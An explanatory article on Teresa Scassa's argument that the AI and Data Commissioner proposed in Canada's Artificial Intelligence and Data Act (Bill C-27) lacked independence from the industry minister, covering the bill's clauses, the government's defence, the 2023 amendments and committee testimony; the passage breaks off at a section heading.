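# Teresa Scassa on the lack of independence of Canada's proposed AI and Data Commissioner

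## The bill, the proposed commissioner and the critic

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. The federal government introduced it in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which died in January 2025 without a final vote. AIDA would have put the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (the Minister) in charge of administering and enforcing its rules. The Minister could have named a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner to help with that work. The official would have come from the Minister's own department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which also supports the growth of the Canadian AI industry.

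Teresa Scassa, who holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy at the University of Ottawa, objected to this arrangement. She made her case most fully in *Regulating AI in Canada*, a 2023 article in the Canadian Bar Review. She argued there that the commissioner would have "no independence" and no security of tenure, and that both the commissioner and the Minister would sit in a department responsible for supporting innovation and economic development. In her view, the bill lacked an actual regulatory body, and she recommended that Canada scrap it and begin a proper consultation.

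*Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work—or a do-over* (Hemmadi, 2023), a report for the business news site The Logic, identified Scassa as a member of the government's AI advisory council. She told Hemmadi that the amendments then under discussion would leave "the overall structure and approach" of the bill in place. Others, including Christelle Tessono, a researcher at the University of Toronto, made the complaint about independence in that report. Scassa also testified on Bill C-27 before the House of Commons industry committee on 26 October 2023. Her closing answers, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #92 for Industry, Science and Technology*, dealt with the privacy part of the bill and the sharing of people's data for "socially beneficial purposes". The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, has cited her May 2022 blog post on the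 federal directive on automated decision-making. The article is still the best source for the argument about the commissioner.

### What Bill C-27 contained

Bill C-27 would have created three statutes, which the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) describes. The first, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, would have replaced the privacy rules for business that Parliament adopted in 2000. It would have let the Privacy Commissioner, who oversees federal privacy law, issue orders to companies and recommend penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher. The second would have set up a tribunal to impose those penalties and hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. The third, AIDA, was new, while the first two had appeared in Bill C-11, which the government introduced in November 2020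 and which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021.

Most of AIDA's duties fell on people responsible for a "high-impact system", meaning those who design it, develop it or make it available for use. In outline, a company would first assess whether its system was high-impact and, if so, identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, then monitor whether its measures worked. It would also keep records of this work and publish a plain-language description of the system. If use of the system caused material harm, or was likely to, the company would have to notify the Minister as soon as feasible.

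Enforcement also began with the Minister. If the Minister had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the Minister could order a company to conduct an audit at its own cost and then to fix what the audit found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the Minister could order the company to stop using it. Filing any of these orders in the Federal Court would have made it enforceable as an order of that court. Breaching the main duties was also an offence, and a court could fine a company up to the greater of $10 million or 3% of its global revenue. A few more serious offences, such as recklessly releasing a system that causes serious injury, carried higher fines and, for individuals, prison terms of up to five years less a day.

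These substantial powers would have applied to "high-impact" systems, but the bill as introduced left the criteria for that term to later regulations. It also left to regulations most of the scheme for administrative monetary penalties (fines a regulator imposes without going to a criminal court). AIDA exempted federal government institutions, so the Minister would have policed only private companies.

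### Ministers, cabinet and Parliament

Scassa's objection turns on who can direct an official and who can remove one. In Canada that depends largely on where the post sits.

A minister, who is a politician and a member of the cabinet, heads each federal department. The department's public servants work under a deputy minister, its most senior civil servant. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau described the relationship between ministers and public servants in his mandate letters, the public instructions that a prime minister gives each minister. His letter to François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister who later introduced Bill C-27, held Champagne accountable to Parliament and responsible for overseeing his department's work (Office of the Prime Minister, 2021). Two years earlier, Trudeau's letter to Champagne's predecessor, Navdeep Bains, explained that public servants are there "to support you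 in the performance of your responsibilities" (Office of the Prime Minister, 2019). Public servants owe the minister professional, non-partisan advice, but they still work for the minister, who answers to Parliament for what they do.

The Governor in Council is the federal cabinet acting formally through the Governor General, the Crown's representative. It makes regulations and many public appointments. Because the cabinet is the government of the day, appointment by the Governor in Council does not by itself make anyone independent of the government; the terms of the appointment matter more. For example, the Governor in Council would have appointed members of the tribunal in Bill C-27 on the Minister's recommendation, for terms of up to five years, and could have removed them only for cause. This protection, known as security of tenure, would have allowed a member to rule against the government's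 wishes and keep the job.

An agent of Parliament, also called an officer of Parliament, is more independent of the government and answers to both Houses of Parliament instead of a minister. The Privacy Commissioner is one. Philippe Dufresne began a seven-year term in that office on 23 June 2022, a week after Champagne introduced Bill C-27.

### From Data Commissioner to AI and Data Commissioner

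The idea of a commissioner predates AIDA and at first had nothing to do with AI. Scassa traces it to the mandate letter that Trudeau sent Bains in December 2019. Trudeau asked him to create new regulations for large digital companies, to protect people's personal data and encourage competition. A "newly created Data Commissioner" would oversee these regulations. He mentioned artificial intelligence in the letter only as a tool for better government.

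By April 2021, the description of the job no longer mentioned large digital companies or regulations to oversee. In the Government of Canada's *Budget 2021* (2021), the finance department proposed $17.6 million over five years, and $3.4 million a year after that, to create a Data Commissioner who would "inform government and business approaches to data-driven issues". The aims were to help protect personal data and "to encourage innovation in the digital marketplace". The proposal appeared in a chapter on helping Canadian businesses grow. In the same chapter, the government proposed $185 million over five years to commercialize Canadian AI, more than ten times the commissioner's funding for the same period.

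In May 2021, the Canadian managing director of a professional association for privacy specialists, writing for the IAPP (2021), noted uncertainty about how a Data Commissioner would work alongside the Privacy Commissioner and the Competition Bureau, and suggested that the new official might serve as a kind of data ethicist. Scassa discussed the concept that same month on a law firm's client call, Osler's *Data Commissioners and Emerging Canadian AI Policy* (2021), a year before the idea appeared in a bill.

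Trudeau's letter to Champagne in December 2021 did not mention a Data Commissioner. He asked for legislation to advance the Digital Charter, a set of ten principles on data and privacy that ISED had published in 2019, and emphasized consumer privacy and fair competition online. He presented AI as something to support through standards, international coordination and the national AI strategy. Six months later, the commissioner reappeared in AIDA with "Artificial Intelligence" added to the title and a third job description, which was to assist the Minister in administering and enforcing the new Act.

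The commissioner's role changed from overseeing companies to informing them to assisting a minister, but its potential powers did not steadily shrink. The 2021 budget gave the commissioner no stated enforcement role, whereas in 2022 the Minister could have delegated to the commissioner nearly every power in AIDA's main part, including the power to order a company to stop using a system. The 2022 commissioner would have had no such power of its own, however. Although Scassa treats the three versions as one evolving role, neither the budget nor the mandate letters had connected a Data Commissioner with a law on AI.

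### The missing consultation

That gap is part of why AIDA surprised people. Scassa wrote that the proposal "had not been the subject of prior public discussion or consultation", which she called a major problem. She contrasted it with the privacy law of 2000, which Parliament built around a model code that businesses, consumer groups and others had already negotiated.

The privacy parts of Bill C-27 had already been discussed in public. The Digital Charter grew out of consultations that began in June 2018, ISED followed it with a discussion paper on privacy reform, and Bill C-11 then put a full draft before the public. There had been some public debate about AI regulation too. In November 2020 the Privacy Commissioner published proposals on it, including changes to the existing privacy law. But these proposals were not a draft of AIDA, and ISED published no draft before June 2022.

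Other critics also complained about the lack of public consultation. Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, knew of only one consultation on AIDA, with the government's AI advisory council, and found no public record of what its members had said. The council was an odd choice because, as Scassa pointed out, its mandate was to advise on building Canada's strengths in AI and did not extend to regulation and governance. In a blog post, Michael Geist (2023), a law professor and colleague of Scassa's at Ottawa, wrote of "a bill that never received a full public consultation" and urged the government to start over.

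In response, Champagne told the industry committee in September 2023 that ISED officials had held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27 with business leaders, academics and civil society. A month later, at the hearing where Scassa testified, the Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull said that "the AIDA portion" had gone through over 300 consultations, but Champagne's figure covered the whole bill and included meetings held after its introduction. Those later meetings may well have shaped the amendments, but they could not have influenced the choice to regulate AI through a minister and a departmental official, because the government had already made it.

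### From first reading to prorogation

The official record of the bill, the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), shows how far it got:

- **16 June 2022:** Champagne introduces Bill C-27 in the House of Commons.
- **24 April 2023:** The House approves the bill at second reading, in votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sends it to the industry committee.
- **26 September 2023:** The committee holds the first of 34 meetings on the bill.
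- **28 November 2023:** The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sends the committee his proposed amendments to AIDA.
- **26 September 2024:** The committee meets on the bill for the last time.
- **6 January 2025:** Prorogation ends the session of Parliament, and the bill dies with it.

Bill C-27 never returned from committee to the full House and never reached the Senate. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) argue that the bill died partly because its own missed opportunities had delayed it. In June 2026 the government revived the privacy half of the project in a new bill, C-36. According to JURIST's *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026), the bill would take enforcement of privacy law for business away from the Privacy Commissioner.

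## How the office would have worked, and why Scassa found no independence in it

Under clause 33(1) of AIDA, the Minister "may designate" a senior official of the Minister's own department as AI and Data Commissioner, whose role was "to assist the Minister in the administration and enforcement of this Part". Clause 33(2) allowed the Minister to delegate to that official any power, duty or function the Minister held under AIDA's main part, except the power to make regulations. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) gives the wording in a clause-by-clause comparison of the bill and its later amendments.

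Both subsections of clause 33 used the word "may", so the Minister could have left the post empty, or filled it and delegated nothing. The clause set no term of office, no minimum list of powers and no procedure for taking a power back. Nothing in it prevented the Minister from withdrawing powers the day after the commissioner used them in a way the Minister disliked, even if the commissioner had a full delegation and looked like a regulator to companies.

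### Tenure, powers and mandate

Scassa spends only about a page of her thirty-page article on the office, and she bases her argument almost entirely on the text of clause 33. She writes that the official would lack tenure "in their role as Commissioner". The qualification matters because a senior public servant has some protection against dismissal from the public service, but clause 33 did not protect the designation as commissioner. An official who angered the Minister could have lost that designation while keeping a government job.

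In Bill C-27, the government gave tenure to members of the proposed privacy tribunal. Charland and colleagues add that a member whose term had expired could have stayed for up to six more months to help decide cases already heard. The government therefore had a model for protecting a decision-maker in the same bill, but did not use it for the AI and Data Commissioner.

Scassa also noted that other federal commissioners have "their own agencies and statutory powers", but this one would have had neither. Staff and money would presumably have come from ISED, and under clause 34 the Minister, not the commissioner, would have designated the analysts who helped to enforce the Act. The Minister would also have had to answer in Parliament for the commissioner's orders, and so would have had good reason to want a say in them.

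Even a Minister with no wish to interfere would have had to regulate AI while leading a department with an economic mandate. Scassa wrote that ISED's economic mandate "should also raise questions regarding independence", particularly since AIDA granted powers both to make policy and to enforce it. She cited the Minister's December 2021 mandate letter as evidence of the department's priorities. In a footnote, she referred readers to an earlier discussion of the problem, an August 2022 article by Mardi Witzel for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Others later raised the problem at the industry committee. According to transcripts on openparliament.ca, Sam Andrey of the Dais spoke of the Minister's "competing roles", and the Conservative MP Brad Vis worried about a conflict between the department's objectives.

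The tenure and mandate arguments are separate, and a change that addressed one would not have addressed the other. If Parliament had put the Minister of Justice in charge of AIDA, much of the conflict between promoting AI and policing it would have disappeared, but a commissioner inside the justice department would have been just as easy to overrule. A fixed term and statutory powers would have protected the commissioner from the Minister's instructions, but the office might still have relied on ISED for its staff and its view of the industry.

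The two arguments also rest on different amounts of evidence. The commissioner's lack of legal independence follows directly from clause 33. The claim that ISED's economic role would have weakened enforcement is a prediction about how people behave, and there is no enforcement record to test it against because AIDA never took effect. Scassa's wording reflects this difference. She states flatly that the commissioner has no independence, but says only that the department's mandate raises questions.

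### Rules, penalties and advice

Scassa also objected that AIDA did not separate making regulations from overseeing compliance with them. Under clause 37, the Minister would have made regulations on record-keeping, how companies describe their systems to the public, notices of harm, and the publication of information that the Minister ordered companies to release. Under clause 36, the Governor in Council (in practice, the cabinet) would have made the rest, including the criteria for a high-impact system, the meaning of "material harm", the measures companies must take against risk, the qualifications of auditors, and what could justify an output that would otherwise count as biased.

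Her objection therefore needs qualifying. The more procedural rules were the only ones that the Minister alone would have both written and enforced. The cabinet would have decided which companies had to comply with the main duties and what those duties involved. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Minister is a member of the cabinet and the minister responsible for an Act normally brings its regulations there. Clause 32 would also have let the Minister issue guidelines on compliance. The commissioner would have had the least power over the rules, and could not have made regulations even under a full delegation.

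Clause 29 of AIDA stated that administrative monetary penalties were meant to promote compliance and not to punish, but left the rest to cabinet regulations. Those regulations would have set which breaches counted as violations, whether each was minor, serious or very serious, how much a company would pay and how it could appeal. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), the government's review of the bill against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, shows that the privacy part capped the penalties in the statute and listed the criteria that the tribunal would have applied. For AIDA, the review said only that future regulations on process and amounts "must meet Charter standards".

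Scassa noted that nobody knew who would decide on these penalties, what procedural safeguards a company would have or who would hear its appeal. The bill let the cabinet settle this by regulation. The clause that Austin and colleagues reproduce expressly allowed regulations under which the Minister would designate the people who ran the scheme. The cabinet could also have used it to set up a decision-maker at arm's length from ISED. The bill required neither, so members of Parliament would have voted on a system of fines without knowing whether the Minister would control it.

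Clause 35 provided for a committee to advise the Minister, which Scassa skeptically called "a gloss of independent input". The clause did not specify who should sit on the committee, give its chair a fixed term or require it to report on its work. Under the clause, the Minister "may" set up the committee and "may" publish its advice, so the Minister could have kept unwelcome advice private. Scassa also cited research on Canadian drug regulation by Vural, Herder and Graham, who found that government-appointed advisory committees drawn largely from the private sector had played a part in making policy. AIDA had no rule on membership, and so no safeguard against private-sector members shaping policy in the same way.

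### Why agile regulation needs a regulator

These objections are part of Scassa's wider argument about AIDA as an attempt at agile regulation. In the preamble to Bill C-27, the government wrote that "an agile regulatory framework is necessary" to help organizations comply with the rules and innovate. "Agile" comes from software development, where it means building a product in short cycles and changing it as users respond. Scassa saw signs of this ambition in how the bill left AIDA's core terms to regulations, which a government can change more easily than a statute, and kept oversight with the Minister instead of giving it to a new or existing regulator.

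Scassa argued that this was a misunderstanding of agility. Drawing on a 2020 World Economic Forum toolkit for regulators, she described agile regulation as a way of working in which a regulator experiments, measures the results and adapts. According to the toolkit, even a fairly rigid legal framework can leave room for this. In her view, AIDA's blanks did not make it agile, since they only moved the job of writing the rules from Parliament to the government.

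Her main example is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed, while the regulator learns what rules the product needs. Canadian securities regulators run one for financial technology, the British privacy regulator has one, and Norway's data protection authority set one up for AI. AIDA had no clause on sandboxes, and Scassa thought such tools often depend on "an actual regulatory body", which the bill lacked.

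One of her examples, Health Canada, complicates the argument because it was setting up a sandbox for advanced therapies even though it is a federal department under a minister. The organization running a sandbox evidently needs expertise and a continuing responsibility for the field, but it does not obviously need independence. An ISED commissioner with enough staff and a stable delegation could perhaps have run one. The agility argument supports the complaint that AIDA had no real regulator well, but it gives much weaker support to the complaint that the commissioner was not independent.

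Scassa also warned that the government might never make the missing regulations. Canada passed an anti-spam law in 2010 that included a right for individuals to sue, but twelve years later that right was still not in force. She attributed the delay to nobody having drafted the regulations. Under clause 41 of AIDA, the cabinet would have chosen when each provision took effect, so the government could have delayed the difficult parts indefinitely.

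### Who decides what counts as a risk

AIDA was also an example of risk regulation, which aims to make companies find and reduce dangers in advance rather than to compensate people afterwards. Scassa thought this approach probably suited AI, because a person harmed by a system may struggle to prove what caused the harm. She recognized many of the approach's usual features in the bill's duties on companies, but concluded that an actual regulator was again "most notably missing".

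It matters who the regulator is because the regulator decides which risks are acceptable. Scassa relied on the American law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that risk regulation is not a neutral tool. Treating discrimination as a risk implies that some of it will happen, and a severe harm to one person can look small beside a large benefit to society. Under AIDA, the Minister who weighed the harm would also have been responsible for delivering the benefit. Scassa read the bill as a signal that harm to individuals and biased output were acceptable for the sake of encouraging innovation, up to the undefined threshold of "high impact".

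Scassa found the same outlook in AIDA's definition of harm, which covered physical or psychological harm, property damage and economic loss suffered by individuals, but not harm to groups or communities. If a hiring system rejects many members of one racial group, each person may lose a job, but the group may also suffer lasting poverty and alienation, which are harder to measure. Scassa compared AIDA with the federal directive on automated decision-making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat wrote for the government's own systems. Officials applying that directive must consider effects on communities and on the sustainability of ecosystems.

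The comparison is useful because both texts came from the same government at about the same time, and the narrower one came from the department that promotes the industry. But it does not prove that the department's mandate caused the difference, because the two texts cover different things. The directive covers decisions by the government itself, which can set whatever standards it likes for its own staff. AIDA had to bind private companies within limited federal powers over trade and criminal law, and Scassa gives those limits considerable weight elsewhere in the article. She also names other signs of ideology in the bill, such as the lack of consultation and the apparent plan to adopt standards written by industry, so the location of the regulator is one part of her explanation.

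### A hiring system under AIDA

A hypothetical case shows where the conflict of interest could have entered. It is an illustration and does not come from Scassa.

Suppose that a company sells software that ranks job applicants to employers across Canada, that ISED has promoted the company as a Canadian success, and that the cabinet has classed hiring software as high-impact. The company's engineers discover that the software ranks applicants over 55 lower without good reason, and that qualified people have probably lost job offers. Federal human rights law prohibits age discrimination, so this is likely biased output, and lost wages are an economic loss. The cabinet's role in classifying software could already create a conflict, because a cabinet worried about the industry could have written the criteria to exclude hiring software.

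The company must first decide whether the harm is "material" under the cabinet's definition, which it has an obvious interest in reading narrowly. If the harm is material, clause 12 requires the company to notify the Minister as soon as feasible. Any notice goes to the department that has been promoting the company, and AIDA does not require the company to tell the applicants.

Under clause 13, the Minister, or the commissioner if the Minister has delegated the power, may demand the company's general account of its safety measures at any time. To demand more detailed records under clause 14, they need reasonable grounds to believe that the system could cause harm or biased output. The company's own notice would provide those grounds. Scassa wrote that the Minister needed reasonable grounds to believe there had been a contravention before acting, which is correct for an audit, but clauses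 13 and 14 require less. The greater danger at this stage is that an official who knows the company is raising money will decide not to request the records.

To order an audit under clause 15, the Minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke a duty or an earlier order. Harm alone is not enough, since a company might take every required measure and still sell a biased product. The Minister chooses whether the company audits itself or hires an independent auditor. The company pays in both cases, and the cabinet sets the auditor's qualifications. Clause 16 then lets the Minister order the company to fix anything mentioned in the audit report. A Minister who wanted to go easy on the company could choose the self-audit and order only minor repairs.

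The hardest decision is whether to stop the system. Under clause 17, the Minister may do so on reasonable grounds to believe that its use creates a serious risk of imminent harm. That test might well be met, since new people apply for jobs every week. But the order would cut off the company's sales. The Minister has to weigh unidentified job applicants against a business whose growth is part of the Minister's mandate, and a commissioner with delegated power would know which side the Minister favoured. Political pressure could also work against the company. If newspapers had picked up the story, a Minister facing questions in Parliament might shut down the system before anyone had examined it properly. An independent commissioner would have given the company some protection against that.

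The company could ask the Federal Court to review such an order. The applicants would have less recourse because, as Scassa observed, AIDA had no procedure for individuals or groups to complain about harm. They could still turn to human rights law if they knew what had happened.

The public would depend largely on the Minister to learn about a problem with a company's AI system. Clause 18 lets the Minister order the company to publish information about its compliance. Clause 28 lets the Minister publish information about the system if there is a serious risk of imminent harm and publication is essential to prevent it. Neither power covers confidential business information, and both are discretionary. Under clause 26, the Minister may also share what the department has learned with the Canadian Human Rights Commission if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken,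 or is likely to break, a law the commission enforces. A conflict of interest could therefore keep the case from both the public and an independent body.

The bill did not say who would impose a penalty under clause 29, and there could be no penalty until the cabinet had made regulations. A company could instead be prosecuted for breaching its duties, but AIDA did not allow both a penalty and a prosecution for the same act. In a prosecution, a judge would decide on guilt and set the fine. Unless the company had already challenged an order, that judge would be the first person from outside the government to rule on the case.

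## The government's defence, the proposed amendments and the committee hearings

In March 2023, nine months after the government introduced AIDA, the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* set out ISED's reasons for putting the commissioner under the Minister. ISED argued that AI regulation was new and would change quickly, so enforcement decisions would also have "important implications for policy". Policymakers and enforcers would therefore have to work closely together in the early years, "under the direction of the Minister".

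### The case for keeping enforcement close to policy

ISED gave no example to illustrate its reasoning, but suppose the first audit under AIDA concerns software that sorts patients in an emergency room. The regulations require the company to reduce the risk of harm, but nobody has yet decided how much testing is enough. Whoever decides that in the first case in effect sets policy for every company that sells such software. An independent commissioner would decide without answering to a minister, and the people drafting the next regulations might hear about it months later. A commissioner inside ISED could tell them the same day, and the Minister would have to defend the result in Parliament.

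A senior official, whom the government made available on condition of anonymity, gave Hemmadi a second argument, that not all regulators are agents of Parliament and that the commissioners of competition and patents are both linked to ISED. This is a fair reply to the view that the AI and Data Commissioner must be an agent of Parliament, but Scassa's comparison was less demanding. She compared the role with commissioners who have their own agencies and statutory powers. The Commissioner of Competition has statutory powers, while the bill gave the AI and Data Commissioner none when the official spoke in October 2023.

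The Government of Canada also described several limits on the Minister in the companion document. Writing the commissioner's role into law would separate the work from ISED's other activities and help build a centre of expertise. Outside analysts, independent auditors and an advisory committee would contribute knowledge. Federal prosecutors, not the Minister, would decide whether to prosecute a company. The commissioner would begin with education and assistance and take on enforcement only after at least two years of consultation and drafting.

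None of this answers Scassa's objection about tenure, because the Minister could still have replaced the head of a separate unit at any time. ISED also wrote as if the office and its powers were certain to exist, although both depended on the Minister. ISED's *Bill C-27 summary* described a commissioner who would support the Minister by monitoring companies, ordering audits and sharing information with other regulators.

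The separate unit is a better answer to the objection about ISED's economic mandate, because the staff auditing a company would not also have been promoting it. But the same Minister would have overseen both groups. ISED's companion document listed "to prominently position Canadian firms and values in global AI development" among AIDA's aims, so the department's own account of the law's purpose included the conflict that worried Scassa. The prosecutors' role only partly addresses the objection. The Minister could not have ordered or stopped a prosecution, but would have decided whether to refer a company to the prosecutors.

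Scassa and ISED disagreed about whether to separate rule-making from oversight. Scassa considered combining them a flaw, while ISED wanted the commissioner's office to support both the drafting and the enforcement of regulations. ISED's argument has some force for a law with so many undefined terms. But it addressed a temporary problem in "the early years", and the government used it to justify a permanent structure, since the bill contained no date or review at which the commissioner would have become more independent.

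ISED's position was closest to Scassa's on agility. It promised to develop and evaluate regulations "on a regular cycle" with the people they affected. This resembles the learning and adjustment she had found missing from AIDA, but the bill did not require anyone to keep the promise.

### What the amendments would have changed

By late 2023 the government had accepted part of the criticism. Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, sent his amendments to the industry committee on 28 November. In an accompanying guide, he acknowledged that many people thought AIDA gave the Minister too many powers and the commissioner no clear role. Some had also complained that enforcement conflicted with ISED's economic priorities. The amendments would have divided the work between the Minister and the commissioner.

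| Power or feature | Bill as introduced | November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a company's compliance documents | Minister | Commissioner |
| Order an audit | Minister | Commissioner, who could also conduct one |
| Receive reports of harm | Minister | Commissioner |
| Share information with other regulators | Minister | Commissioner |
| Order a company to fix a breach | Minister | Minister |
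| Order a company to stop using a system | Minister | Minister |
| Publish information about a breach | Minister | Minister |
| Choice of commissioner | Minister, from ISED's senior officials | Unchanged |
| Fixed term or protection from removal | None | None |

The commissioner would have gained considerable new investigative powers. If the commissioner had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to, the commissioner could have entered its offices, copied its data and tested its AI systems. The commissioner could also have demanded a company's accountability framework, its written account of who manages risk and how, without any grounds for suspicion. Each year the commissioner would have had to publish a report on enforcement on a website, but would not have had to submit it to Parliament.

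Under new clause 15.1, the Minister could have requested an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The commissioner would have had less protection when pursuing an audit the Minister opposed. No clause let the Minister forbid an audit, but the Minister could still have removed the commissioner, and new clause 33(4) would have given the Minister all of the commissioner's powers while the post was vacant. A Minister who disliked an investigation could therefore have ended the commissioner's designation, left the post empty and taken over the investigation.

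The commissioner would also have continued to depend on ISED for staff, since the amendments allowed the commissioner to delegate audits to employees of the Minister's department. The government said that the commissioner "would still sit within ISED". It intended the commissioner to carry out key functions independently, while the Minister would keep the power to make companies take remedial action.

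A hypothetical example is hiring software that ranks older applicants lower. The amendments put AI used in employment on an initial list of high-impact uses, so the cabinet could have excluded the software only by changing the list, after considering factors such as the effects on human rights. This would have met part of Scassa's complaint that AIDA left its central term to regulations. But the amendments would also have narrowed companies' reporting duty to serious harm. The government's examples of serious harm were death and bodily harm, so lost job offers might not have qualified.

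If the commissioner learned of the problem some other way, an audit could have gone ahead without the Minister's approval. The commissioner could then have recommended changes to the company's accountability framework, but only the Minister, or a commissioner to whom the Minister had delegated the power, could have ordered the company to correct or withdraw the software. The Minister would have found it harder to prevent an investigation, but the conflict of interest would have remained at the end of the case, when the Minister could have done nothing about the findings just as easily as before.

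On 30 October, Hemmadi reported Scassa's view that the changes left the bill's overall structure in place. The full text came four weeks later, but she already had the outline from Champagne's overview to the committee on 3 October, which included a stronger role for the commissioner as one of its five topics. Her remark was about the whole bill and did not single out the commissioner. It nevertheless fits the full text, which left the commissioner's location, appointment and lack of tenure unchanged. The commissioner's powers did change, so her earlier statement that it had none of its own would no longer have been true.

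### What the committee heard

Scassa's testimony to the industry committee, at meeting 92 in October 2023, adds little on the AI and Data Commissioner. According to the openparliament.ca transcript, she objected in her closing answers on data sharing that organizations would not have to notify the Privacy Commissioner, and warned that people would not trust such sharing without transparency and "the potential for some oversight". Another witness, Brenda McPhail of McMaster University, told the Bloc Québécois MP Sébastien Lemire the same thing as Scassa about AIDA's lack of regulatory sandboxes.

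Another witness, Andrey of the Dais, wanted a commissioner independent of the Minister, "ideally through a parliamentary appointment", with enough resources, a way to receive public complaints and the power to audit companies before anything went wrong. He also raised a gap that the amendments did not address. AIDA covered the companies that sold facial recognition to the police, for example, but not the federal police who used it. If Parliament later extended the law to government, he argued, an ISED official would be badly placed to oversee the rest of the public sector. When the Liberal MP Viviane LaPointe later asked about the difficulty of regulation in general, Andrey called the model worrisome because the regulator was "so deeply embedded within the department".

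Alexander Jarvie, a partner at the business law firm Davies Ward Phillips & Vineberg, was as firm as the advocacy groups, calling some independence from the ministry "imperative". He thought an officer of Parliament would be a good way to achieve it. He was answering Brian Masse, a New Democrat, who had proposed a commissioner similar to the Auditor General and free of the Minister's political influence. Masse believed the committee could write such an office into the existing bill but wanted legal advice first. Brad Vis, a Conservative, doubted that the government had the expertise to regulate AI at all, and his colleague Williams asked whether the commissioner should be an officer of Parliament.

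According to the House of Commons transcript, an opening statement at meeting 96 cited the companion document's explanation for using a departmental official but still called for an independent commissioner. The policy researcher Vass Bednar saw a "natural tension" in doing AI work within ISED and said that a similar tension was already visible "on the competition side". If she was right, the competition regulator, which the official had cited as an example of a regulator linked to ISED, had the same problem.

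At meeting 102, Ana Brandusescu of McGill University warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to the House of Commons transcript, she drew a comparison with nuclear agencies that had to promote and regulate the same technology, and said that combining the two roles would "inevitably favour commercial interests". Her warning and Scassa's argument about ISED's mandate are both predictions.

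These critics reached the same conclusion as Scassa, but they were not all independent of one another. Christelle Tessono, whose 2022 report with Stevens and colleagues preceded Scassa's article, led the work that Andrey presented to the committee. She later signed proposed amendments with McPhail and the technology executive Jim Balsillie. Jarvie and Bednar's agreement is therefore more informative than another signature on a joint letter would have been.

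### Different remedies

That group proposed the most detailed alternative. On 1 March 2024, Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* that the government's amendments "fail completely to tackle this fundamental problem". They redrafted clause 33 to make the commissioner an officer of Parliament, borrowing the wording that created the Privacy Commissioner. The new commissioner would have had separate staff, a fixed term and the power to receive complaints and send urgent reports to Parliament. Their draft let either the Minister or the commissioner stop a dangerous system, so that neither could block the other in an emergency. It would also have abolished the Minister's advisory committee, which they considered opaque.

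But they called this a minimum and still wanted Parliament to remove AIDA from Bill C-27 and start again. More than 25 organizations and individuals had made the same request in a December 2023 open letter, announced in OpenMedia's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* (2023). A coalition of civil liberties organizations, one of the groups behind the March package, had already asked for independent oversight in its own brief (ICLMG, 2023).

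In his testimony, Balsillie also asked whether the job should go to the Privacy Commissioner, since AI and data "hang out together" and that office already existed. This would have avoided creating a new agency, but would have required a privacy office to judge many harms unrelated to privacy, such as injuries from faulty software. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, wanted the regulator outside any single ministry because AI also raised questions of national security and foreign affairs, but he said, "How to do that right I don't know".

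Brandusescu and her McGill colleague Renée Sieber did not think a more independent commissioner would be enough. They told Hemmadi that the government should drop the bill and write a new one that dealt with monopolies and workers' rights. Scassa also wanted the government to start again, but she emphasized the process. She told him there was "no prize" for being the first country with an AI law and proposed a national conversation about how to govern AI.

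### Support for the departmental model and other priorities

At least one witness was content for the commissioner to be in ISED. That witness wanted a "quarterback" to coordinate AI work across the government rather than a commissioner like the Privacy Commissioner, who is "more of a police officer". A technology department seemed the natural place for a coordinator. The amendments would have suited this role fairly well, because they let the commissioner exchange information with other regulators and make arrangements to help them. A coordinator needs cooperation from other departments and needs less protection from the Minister than an investigator does, but the government also wanted the commissioner to investigate companies.

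Many businesses were more concerned about what the law would cover. Hemmadi reported that startup and corporate executives feared leaving definitions to later regulations would create uncertainty and stifle innovation. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent the committee comments on the amendments in March 2024, on the same day as the civil society package.

Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, objected to the concentration of power at ISED for a different reason. Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA the challenges ahead part 2*, contrasted AIDA's centralized approach with the decentralized approaches that Britain and the United States were adopting. Sookman (2024) later argued that AIDA undermined Parliament by giving too much power to ISED's bureaucrats. An independent commissioner would not have answered his objection, and the amendments arguably made the problem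 worse, because they moved investigative powers from an elected Minister to an unelected official without making that official answerable to Parliament.

Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at Scassa's university, disagreed with her about timing. Quaid told the committee that further improvements were desirable but that it should concentrate on "what is achievable now", because delay was "just not an option". Champagne had similarly warned, when he sent the amendments, that without AIDA, AI systems in many industries would remain unregulated for many more years, and that expectations would be hard to change once the technology was everywhere. The critics could reply that a weak regulator might also have become hard to change once companies and officials were used to it.

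## The Privacy Commissioner and other models of an independent regulator

Scassa compared the AI and Data Commissioner with other federal commissioners, who have their own agencies and statutory powers. The most useful comparison is the Privacy Commissioner, who already investigates how technology companies use personal data. Bill C-27 would have strengthened the Privacy Commissioner's office while creating a far more dependent commissioner for AI.

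### The protections of an agent of Parliament

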